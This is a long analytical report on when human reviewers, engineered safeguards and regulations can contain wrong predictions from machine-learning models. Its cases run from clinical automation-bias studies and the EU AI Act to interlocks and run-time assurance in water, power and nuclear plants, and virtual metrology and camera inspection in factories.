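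People can also follow advice they distrust. In a small 2026 study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them anyway. A hospital therefore cannot use a survey of trust to find out whether its staff catch errors. The same study cites an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists had the opposite problem and relied little on AI advice overall.

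A model's advice can help overall despite automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. If all errors are equally harmful, the feedback would help on average unless it was wrong more than 74% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback, that threshold is about 58%. But the harm may outweigh an average gain in accuracy if the few AI errors that people accept lead to irreversible actions.

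These experiments probably do not show how well people catch errors in routine work. In the mammography and ChatGPT studies, researchers made 30% to 50% of the recommendations wrong, so participants had frequent chances to notice a mistake. A plant inspector whose model is wrong 3% of the time sees about 32 correct predictions for every wrong one, and may become less watchful. People may also be more careful than usual when they know researchers are studying them.

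### Does working with a model weaken the reviewer?

A reviewer who gets used to a model may become worse at the task she is supposed to check. If she corrected 50% of errors instead of 60%, the total in the opening example would rise from 314 to 344. She would also be less useful when the model abstains or breaks down.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, sometimes with AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at several centres. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in only 22.4% of those they did without AI.

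The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A later trial in Norway did not find a loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

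| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI phase than before it. The fall in the 2025 study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, or about 27% lower odds of finding an adenoma. In the Norwegian trial, the 95% interval for the change was 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so a loss that large looks unlikely there, though a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths and the Norwegian trial included few doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

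The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring signal. Together, the results do not establish that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy, but they justify checking whether it does. A plant can run a similar check on its inspectors by having them judge some batches without the model every month and comparing their accuracy over time.

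People may also learn to make the same mistakes as a model. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning reduced this effect in a similar task, in which people classified tissue samples.

### Ways to organise review

The table applies the same reviewer's rates to different arrangements. The third row assumes that the model's 1,000 least confident predictions include 180 of its 300 errors. The last two rows assume that two reviewers make mistakes independently.

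| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| One reviewer checks everything | 180 | 194 | 314 |
| One reviewer checks the 1,000 least confident | 108 | 16 | 208 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 252 | 384 | 432 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 108 | 4 | 196 |

**Reviewing selected cases** also saves time. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases take 833 hours and 1,000 take 83. But the calculation assumes that people judge a case the same way when the model abstains as when there is no model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by hiding every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, from half of their clinicians and replacing each with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

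Accuracy on these decisions was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for clinicians working without AI. Unnecessary treatments returned to about their original level (41%), but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the absence of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although all had confirmed that they understood it did not mean this.

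The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue might explain part of the rise. On the other hand, the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would still show some wrong ones. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. This was an exploratory finding, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

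**Two reviewers** help only if they judge independently and the rule for combining their judgements suits the decision. If either can overturn a prediction, they overturn more correct predictions than one reviewer would, but this rule is safer for vetoing an irreversible action. Of the 100 good batches that the model would have scrapped, two independent reviewers would save 84, compared with 60 for one reviewer. They would also send about 36 bad batches for an unnecessary test, compared with 18. Real reviewers find some of the same cases hard, so the true gain would be smaller. The clinical trials above did not measure it because they tested people working alone.

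**Judging before seeing the prediction** should in theory protect a reviewer's independence. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

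This does not show that seeing the AI first is safer, because the AI scored 87% to 90% alone and physicians who leaned on it would do well. The researchers did not test whether judging first helps people catch planted errors. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from ordinary access to a language model. Physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

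Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answer was less independent when it came after the physician's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore get the model's answer before giving it the doctor's. Whichever order is better, recording the reviewer's first answer also lets the hospital count how often the prediction changed a right answer to a wrong one.

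**Showing uncertainty** has the clearest measured benefit against deliberate errors. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

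The trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, which may detect errors that researchers inserted more easily than errors that language models tend to share. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which covers many more tasks, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The benefit probably depends on whether the displayed uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones.

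**Showing explanations** has a weaker record. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully prevent this. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone when generative AI explained its answer. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and a larger average gain does not mean that people caught more errors.

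The model and the person can also **divide the work**, each doing the part they are better at. *AutoAnalysis* finds that combinations organised this way performed better, but again this is a correlation. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit.

Every review has a **time limit**, even if nobody sets one deliberately. The physicians in Pakistan all had 75 minutes for six cases, so the results do not show how they would have performed with less time. The default when time runs out also matters. If the action goes ahead unless somebody objects by noon, an overworked reviewer approves it by doing nothing. A plant can make the same deadline safer by holding the batch if nobody has answered.

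### What EU law expects of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

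Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum figure. For systems that keep learning while in use, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later predictions.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A model that only separates good batches from defective ones would probably fall into neither group.

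In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies call for. He argued that the policies also do harm by making it seem acceptable to use a faulty algorithm. He proposed requiring agencies to show beforehand that using the algorithm is justified and that the planned oversight works.

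The National Academies also object that medical AI often advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems generally have to show before use that a system is safe without human intervention. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) advises against tools that make clinicians liable for errors without giving them meaningful control, because this is unfair to them.

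A defender of the Act can reply that it does not rely on people alone. Article 15 separately requires accuracy, and Article 14 requires developers to design for automation bias. Besides catching individual errors, a person can notice that a sensor has failed and switch the system off. Evidence that people with AI do better than people alone also supports keeping both the people and the AI.

This answers part of Green's criticism, but people who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it, as the physicians in Pakistan did after 20 hours of training. The Act would give more protection if regulators read "effectively" as requiring a measured result, which is close to what Green proposed.

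An organisation can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting known errors among the predictions, provided it can stop the resulting actions in time. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors and overturns 100 of 5,000 correct predictions. Her true rate is probably between 50% and 70% for catching planted errors and between 1.6% and 2.4% for overturning correct predictions. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, these ranges are too wide to tell whether she reduces the total number of errors. She probably misses at least 30% of wrong predictions, and more if the model's real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

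## How do power, water and nuclear operators contain a wrong prediction?

If a reviewer misses 30% or more of a model's wrong predictions, a power or water company can't rely on that reviewer alone to prevent an accident. Its engineers can also set up the plant so that a wrong prediction does little damage even when nobody notices it. They have long done this for faulty valves, faulty gauges and human mistakes, and most of the same methods work for machine-learning models.

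### Where operators use models

Operational technology is the computers and devices that run physical equipment. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The agencies list established and potential uses, from small models inside a single machine's controller to language models in a company's offices. The table groups the main uses and adds actions that could follow from a wrong prediction.

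| Use | Possible action | What may be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, for example of grid frequency | Cut off some customers | Harm to people who depend on the supply |
| Anomaly detection | Stop a machine, or leave it running | A wrecked machine, if the fault was real |
| Maintenance prediction | Replace a part, or postpone the work | A failure that the work would have prevented |
| Advice to operators | Open a dam's gates | Flooding downstream |
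| Direct control | Change the chemical dose in drinking water | Exposure of people who have drunk it |

### Is there a safe state?

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can stay without harming anyone. For many machines, that state is "off". This is almost true of a nuclear reactor, whose protection system can trip it (stop the chain reaction), but operators must still cool the fuel. If the trip was unnecessary, they can restart the reactor later.

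Suppose a needless trip costs a 1,000-megawatt plant one day's output. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that is $1.2 million. If failing to trip in a real emergency would cost $10 billion, the threshold formula gives 1.2 / (1.2 + 10,000), or about 1 in 8,300. The plant should trip the reactor whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds that threshold.

Frequent reactor trips add risk because the protection system can fail each time it is needed. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes a model that identifies turbine maintenance a plant could skip. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip more often and cause the reactor to trip too. If the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one reactor trip a year to three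 would cut the average time between failures from 10,000 years to about 3,300. The model would triple the risk of such a failure even though it has no connection to the protection system.

Many decisions on a power grid or water network have no option that is safe for everyone. Cutting power to one district may save the rest of the grid from collapse, but someone there may need a breathing machine at home. Closing a water main keeps contaminated water out of houses but leaves fire crews without water. Opening a dam's gates may flood a village, but the water may rise over the top of the dam if they stay shut.

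The company has to decide beforehand which harm is smaller, because a rule such as "when in doubt, switch it off" doesn't work for these actions. It can spend money to reduce the smaller harm, for instance by giving a hospital its own generator. CISA and its partners note that each sector has its own safety states and procedures.

### The arithmetic of an interlock

Suppose a water company lets a model control the pump that fills a storage tank. A separate switch, called an interlock, cuts the pump's power when the tank is nearly full. The model sends one wrong command a year that would make the tank overflow, and the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years on average.

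Now suppose a tenth of the wrong commands come from a faulty level sensor that the interlock also reads. The sensor shows a half-empty tank, so the model keeps pumping and the interlock does nothing. The expected number of overflows a year is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

or one in about nine years. In general,

accidents per year = w × (s + (1 − s) × q)

where w is the number of wrong commands a year, s is the share of them whose cause also disables the interlock, and q is the chance that the interlock fails on the others.

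| Change to the tank | Overflows per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (shared sensor) | 0.109 | 9 years |
| Interlock fails once in 1,000 demands | 0.101 | 10 years |
| Model sends half as many wrong commands | 0.055 | 18 years |
| Only 1% of wrong commands have a shared cause | 0.020 | 50 years |
| Interlock has its own sensor | 0.010 | 100 years |

Making the interlock ten times more reliable adds less than a year to the gap, while a second sensor adds about 90 years. That benefit depends on the two sensors being independent, but they may share a power supply or network, or the same technician may have set both wrongly. An attacker could also alter both readings. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different kinds of sensor,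 separate teams, and different hardware and training data.

The number of wrong commands is the hardest figure to obtain. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 test commands without an error. At 10,000 commands a year, that rate would produce 10 wrong commands a year, which could cause an overflow every 10 years even with an independent interlock. The regulators conclude that confidence may have to come from the design of the whole system.

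Where stopping also does harm, the interlock must avoid needless stops. Suppose each level sensor has a 1% chance of missing a full tank and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm in any week. An interlock that stops the pump when either of two sensors shows a full tank misses only 0.01% of full tanks, but it stops the pump needlessly in about 2% of weeks. If it instead uses three sensors and stops the pump only when at least two show a full tank, both figures are about 0.03%. This too assumes that the sensors fail independently.

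### Limiting the commands

The simplest limit is to give the model no way to send commands, so that a maintenance model, for example, can produce bad advice but can't open a valve. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the model without giving the model lasting access to that network.

If a model controls equipment, ordinary software can check each command and reject any value outside a fixed range. When every value within that range is safe, a wrong prediction may waste electricity but can't cause an accident.

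Such ranges are easy to define for a single command but harder for a sequence. A rule that lets the model open a valve by at most 2 percentage points a minute still allows it to open the valve by 60 points in half an hour. Limits can also be too tight. If the model may choose only pump speeds between 49% and 51%, the company might as well fix the speed at 50% and do without the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits can restrict a model so much that the limiter in effect runs the plant.

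### Switching to a simple controller

A more flexible method is run-time assurance. The model controls the plant while a separate monitor watches for danger, and the monitor hands control to a simple backup whose behaviour engineers have verified. For the tank, it works like this:

1. The model sets the speed of the pump.
2. The monitor reads the water level once a minute from its own sensor.
3. If the level reaches a switching point, the monitor disconnects the model and the backup controller stops the pump.
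4. An operator finds the cause before reconnecting the model.

The switching point has to leave enough time for the backup to work. Suppose the tank overflows at 5 metres and the level can rise by 0.1 metres a minute. Up to a minute may pass before the next reading, the pump takes three minutes to stop, and the sensor may read 0.1 metres too low. The monitor must then switch at

5.0 − 0.1 × (1 + 3) − 0.1 = 4.5 metres

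A monitor that waited until the level reached 4.9 metres could detect the danger correctly and still let the tank overflow. Control engineers apply the same reasoning to more complicated plants by looking for an invariant set, a range of conditions that the plant never leaves once the backup takes over. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that such sets are typically conservative. In the tank example, the model cannot use the top half-metre.

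Stopping the pump is safe only while the tank has water. If the tank supplies a hospital, engineers also need a lower switching point, at which the backup starts the pump. A backup for a power grid is harder to design because it may have to balance supply and demand for hours.

The monitor can also check the model's inputs and switch when they are unlike the training data, though the example of the air-quality sensor in winter shows that this misses some failures. If engineers use a second machine-learning model as the monitor, they have to show that it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first, which is difficult when both were trained on the same records.

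### Alternative sensors and manual control

A physical calculation can reveal a bad sensor without any machine learning. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres. If flow meters show 300 cubic metres an hour coming in and 200 going out, the level should rise by 1 metre an hour. If the level gauge shows no change, either one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking. This check could have caught the faulty sensor that disabled the interlock.

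People can make similar checks. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare a model's output with vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or with what they can see and hear at the machine. Staff also need practice running the plant without the model.

Manual control is a safeguard only if operators have time to use it. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. Where a failure could significantly affect safety, they separate systems whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it from systems where verification may take too long. In the second group, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the consequences.

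When the tank is at 3.5 metres and the pump is running at full speed, an operator has 15 minutes before it overflows. If good forecasts encourage the company to keep the tank at 4.4 metres, she has six minutes. An operator who needs 10 minutes to notice the problem and shut off the pump by hand can then no longer prevent an overflow, even if the model is no less accurate than before.

*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes OECD Nuclear Energy Agency workshops where nuclear specialists considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers, which could include checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They also concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough where a failure would have serious consequences.

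### Acting in stages

A company can also carry out an action in stages. Suppose a model recommends new pump settings for 20 pumping stations. The company could change the settings at one station and wait a day, then change four more, then the rest. Before it starts, it should have a rollback plan that includes a copy of the old settings, the readings that would make it stop, and who may order the change reversed. If the new settings damage pumps, the company may lose the pumps at one station instead of at all 20.

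The wait between stages must be long enough for a problem to appear. If the model changed a chemical dose and the laboratory needed two days to detect a mistake, a one-day wait would let the second stage begin before the laboratory could detect a mistake in the first. Returning to the old settings limits the damage, but it doesn't repair a pump or recall water that people have already drunk.

CISA and its partners recommend introducing a model first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in the working plant. They also advise keeping a record of a known good state that operators can return to.

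### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must come with enough context for staff to act on it.

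Thirty days is a useful target because it may leave time for a hold, in which engineers inspect the generator before they replace anything. But the example mentions only the risk of replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be far worse, and the three targets might not reveal it. If a fault that wrecks generators occurs once in 20 years, a model that never detects it could meet every target for a decade. The company should add a target for missed failures and test the model on records of that fault from other generators.

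CISA and its partners also tell operators to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI, for example when the model's output falls below a performance or safety limit, but leave the numbers to the operator. Suppose a forecast of electricity demand is normally wrong by more than 3% in one hour out of 20. A company could go back to its old method after three such hours in a row. If the errors were independent, it would switch needlessly about once a year. If the model deteriorated so that half its forecasts were that far off, the company would switch after about 14 hours on average. Real forecast errors tend to come in runs, so needless switches would be more frequent. Fourteen hours may be acceptable for planning tomorrow's generation but is far too slow for a model that controls a valve.

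The agencies are most cautious about letting a model control equipment directly. They advise operators to limit this unless a person is involved in the decision, because a problem can escalate before anyone is aware of it. But if events move too fast for a person to notice, they also move too fast for that person to approve each command carefully, and even people who have time miss many errors. At that speed, human involvement has to mean setting limits in advance and stopping the system when it reaches them.

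The agencies' guidance is blunter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can produce plausible but false information. Any improvement in accuracy since 2025 would weaken the agencies' argument but not remove it. The agencies also point out that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers, and that it is hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Both problems make it difficult to show in advance how often a safety decision would be wrong. A language model could still summarise maintenance records for an engineer who checks the originals.

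All this advice is voluntary, and the document creates no legal duties.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when something goes wrong. The main general standard for electrical and electronic equipment, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that is seldom needed, level 1 allows an average failure rate between 1 in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and level 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The tank's interlock, with 1 failure in 100 demands, would be at the strict end of level 1.

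The standard was written for conventional engineering, in which people specify what a program should do and then check that it does. A trained model has no such specification. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 therefore classifies AI by how an organisation uses it and how far engineers can apply existing methods to it.

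The highest usage level is for AI that can make automatic decisions within a safety system. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI separated well enough to have no effect on it. The technology is also sorted into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for class I, which can include a simple formula with numbers that engineers chose by hand. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III.

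At level D, engineers can follow the risk-reduction methods of existing standards whatever the class of the AI. This is a strong reason to keep a model separate from the safety equipment, but doing so may be harder than it looks. In the report, an example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The model that controls the pump seems to belong at that level, because each of its wrong commands requires the interlock to act. The turbine model that led to more reactor trips seems to belong there too.

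TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. The British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current in August 2026. Part 1 of a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system that uses AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body. DIN still listed part 1 as a project in May 2026. Part 3, which will give examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

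### What nuclear regulators accept

Nuclear regulators have neither banned AI nor given it general approval. In a joint paper, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, with several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer. They say that failure in some applications would have such serious consequences that using AI there would be very hard to justify. They accept AI more readily where failure is tolerable and the benefit is clear, as when a machine handles radioactive material to reduce workers' radiation dose. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance in any of the three countries.

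The US regulator finished a review of its own rules in October 2024. It examined its regulations and more than 500 Regulatory Guides, and NRC describes the framework as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International puts the number of guides with potential gaps at 71. The gaps fall into eight categories, which NRC slides list. One is "implied manual actions", where a guide seems to assume that a person will do the work. Another is periodic testing and monitoring. (Readers looking for these documents may find them under a new name. As NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains, an executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications.)

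British rules set goals and leave the methods to the operator, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes how regulators and nuclear companies worked through two possible uses of models that classify images or video. They found no fundamental reason the proposals would conflict with existing rules. ONR adds that an operator may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

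The American and British conclusions are therefore only that their frameworks can accommodate AI. The operator must still prove that a particular model is safe where it is used, and the three regulators doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance.

### Evidence from working plants

ONR reports few examples of AI operating in nuclear installations, particularly for safety-related functions. The UK project consisted of workshops about possible uses, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's specialists discussed a mock case. CISA's generator is fictional, so its 25% cut in downtime is only a target. The argument for these safeguards therefore relies mostly on engineers' experience with other unreliable equipment and on calculations like the one for the tank.

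An operator can measure the rate of wrong commands instead of assuming it by recording every command that a limit or interlock blocks, along with the cause. Suppose the water company's interlock blocks 12 wrong commands in five years. The model then makes about 2.4 demands a year on the interlock, with a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 4.2, rather than the one a year the engineers assumed. With an independent interlock that fails once in 100 demands, the tank would overflow about once in 42 years instead of once in 100. The log omits wrong commands that share a cause with a failure of the interlock, because the interlock does not block them. To find those, the company has to feed false readings into the level sensor while the pump is disconnected and check whether the interlock still acts.

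## When can a factory scrap or release products on a model's prediction?

Unlike a power grid, a factory can usually hold a doubtful item and measure it. In the earlier batch example, holding and testing was better than either scrapping or shipping over a wide range of probabilities. Acting on a prediction alone makes sense mainly when measurement is slow, expensive or destructive. Manufacturers want the models because measurement often has one of these problems.

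### Predicting a wafer instead of measuring it

A silicon wafer holds several thousand chips on average, and a factory builds them up layer by layer in a couple of hundred steps (*Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching*, 2023). After some steps, workers measure a feature such as film thickness or etch depth on a sample of wafers and compare the results with upper and lower limits. Measuring takes time and often destroys the wafer (*Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2025). Virtual metrology replaces some of these measurements with a model's predictions from the machine's sensor data.

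Suppose a factory measures one wafer in 25. A machine that goes wrong just after a measurement can spoil 24 wafers before the next measurement. A model that makes a prediction for every wafer might raise an alarm at the first bad one. The factory then has to pass the wafer on, repair it or scrap it. Workers can wash off a badly exposed light-sensitive coating and apply a new one, but they can't put back material that a machine has etched away. Passing on a bad wafer is also hard to undo, because the next layer covers the fault.

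Factories can also use the prediction to adjust the machine for the next wafer, which engineers call run-to-run control. If a film is on its target of 100 nanometres but the model predicts 104, the controller will shorten the next run, and the next film will come out at about 96. Kao, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* that using an unreliable prediction this way may be worse than using none.

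### When to measure after all

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system*, proposed checking each prediction with a reliance index between 0 and 1. The factory relies on the prediction if the index is above a threshold; otherwise somebody has to examine the result further, for instance by measuring the wafer.

The index comes from running two different models on the same wafer, such as a neural network and a simpler regression. Each prediction has a margin of error, which engineers draw as a bell curve, and the index is the area that the two curves share. If both curves have standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance d apart, then

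reliance index = 2Φ(−d / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 2 nanometres, predictions of 100 and 101 have an index of 0.80, and predictions of 100 and 104 have an index of 0.32. A factory that can tolerate a gap of 3 nanometres would set its threshold at 0.45, the index for that gap. It would accept the first wafer and measure the second.

Like the models in an ensemble, the two models may agree and both be wrong about an unusual wafer. The patent *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system* therefore adds a global similarity index, which compares the wafer's sensor readings as a whole with those used to build the model. Individual similarity indices make the same comparison for each sensor and help engineers find the one responsible for a deviation.

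Checking the sensor readings together can reveal a problem that no single reading shows. Suppose heater power and temperature normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the wafer is ordinary. Its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the readings are from average while accounting for correlations, is also about 1.5. If the power is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the temperature 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, perhaps because the heater is failing. The factory should measure that wafer even if the two models agree.

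The factory also has to measure some randomly chosen wafers that pass both checks, for the same reason that inspectors have to open some parts a detector did not flag.

*Global and Local Virtual Metrology Models for a Plasma Etch Process* (Lynn, Ringwood and MacGearailt, 2012) reports a test of virtual metrology on data from an industrial etching chamber. The test produced useful estimates of etching speed over many thousands of wafers and several maintenance stops. The most accurate models were Gaussian processes with a moving window, which use only recent wafers. These models need a steady supply of new measurements, so they can reduce physical metrology but not end it. The study measured the accuracy of the estimates, and a factory would still have to work out how many good wafers it would scrap by acting on them.

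*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) still lists scarce measurements, drifting processes and differences between machines as open problems. Scarce measurements also make it hard to check a prediction's uncertainty. A factory that measures one wafer in 25 has to process about 5,000 wafers to collect 199 calibration cases for conformal prediction, and the process may drift in the meantime.

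### Inspecting parts with a camera

In automated visual inspection, a camera photographs every part, a model scores how likely the part is to be defective, and the line rejects parts that score above a cut-off. A lower cut-off lets fewer defects escape but rejects more good parts. Either error can be permanent, because the factory may melt down a good part or a customer may build a cracked one into a machine.

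Suppose a factory makes a million metal castings, of which 1,000 are cracked. Scrapping a good casting costs $20, and shipping a cracked one costs $5,000. The last column of the table shows the cost if inspectors accurately recheck every rejected casting for $2 each.

| Cut-off | Cracked castings shipped | Good castings rejected | Cost if rejects are scrapped | Cost if rejects are rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
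| Low | 10 | 30,000 | $650,000 | $112,000 |
| Middle | 50 | 5,000 | $350,000 | $262,000 |
| High | 200 | 500 | $1,010,000 | $1,003,000 |

The middle cut-off is cheapest if the line scraps every reject, but the low cut-off is cheapest if rejects get a second check, because a false alarm then costs $2 instead of $20. The factory can therefore reduce both kinds of permanent error by using the model to choose which castings people inspect.

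The PPV depends on how common defects are, so results on a benchmark, a standard dataset for comparing methods, can be misleading about such a line. At the middle cut-off, 99.5% of the model's rejections would be correct on a benchmark where half the photographs show cracks, but only 16% on the production line.

A benchmark also usually gives little information about how a model handles defects that nobody has seen before. A model that sorts castings into "good", "cracked" and "porous" has no category for a casting with sand stuck in it, and may classify it as good with high confidence. As with rare products, the overall sensitivity can be high despite this problem. If new faults make up 5% of defects, a model that misses all of them but catches 95% of the others still has a sensitivity of about 90%.

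Anomaly detection does not require examples of each defect. Developers train the model only on good castings, and it flags anything that looks different. It can catch a new kind of defect if the defect is visible in the photograph. But it may also flag a harmless change, such as slightly darker metal from another supplier.

Developers can estimate how well a model detects new types of defect by leaving one known type out of training at a time and testing the model on that type. Even if the model caught all ten types that a factory knew about, it might miss up to 26% of new types, by the same calculation as for the ten hospitals. That figure assumes that future defects will resemble the known ones about as much as the known ones resemble each other.

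### Estimating what a plant cannot measure in time

Chemical plants run continuously, so a laboratory result may arrive after the material has moved on. A soft sensor is a model that estimates that result from instruments that respond immediately. In an ammonia plant, for example, carbon monoxide can poison the catalyst that speeds up the reaction, and the laboratory measures the gas too slowly for operators to respond promptly.

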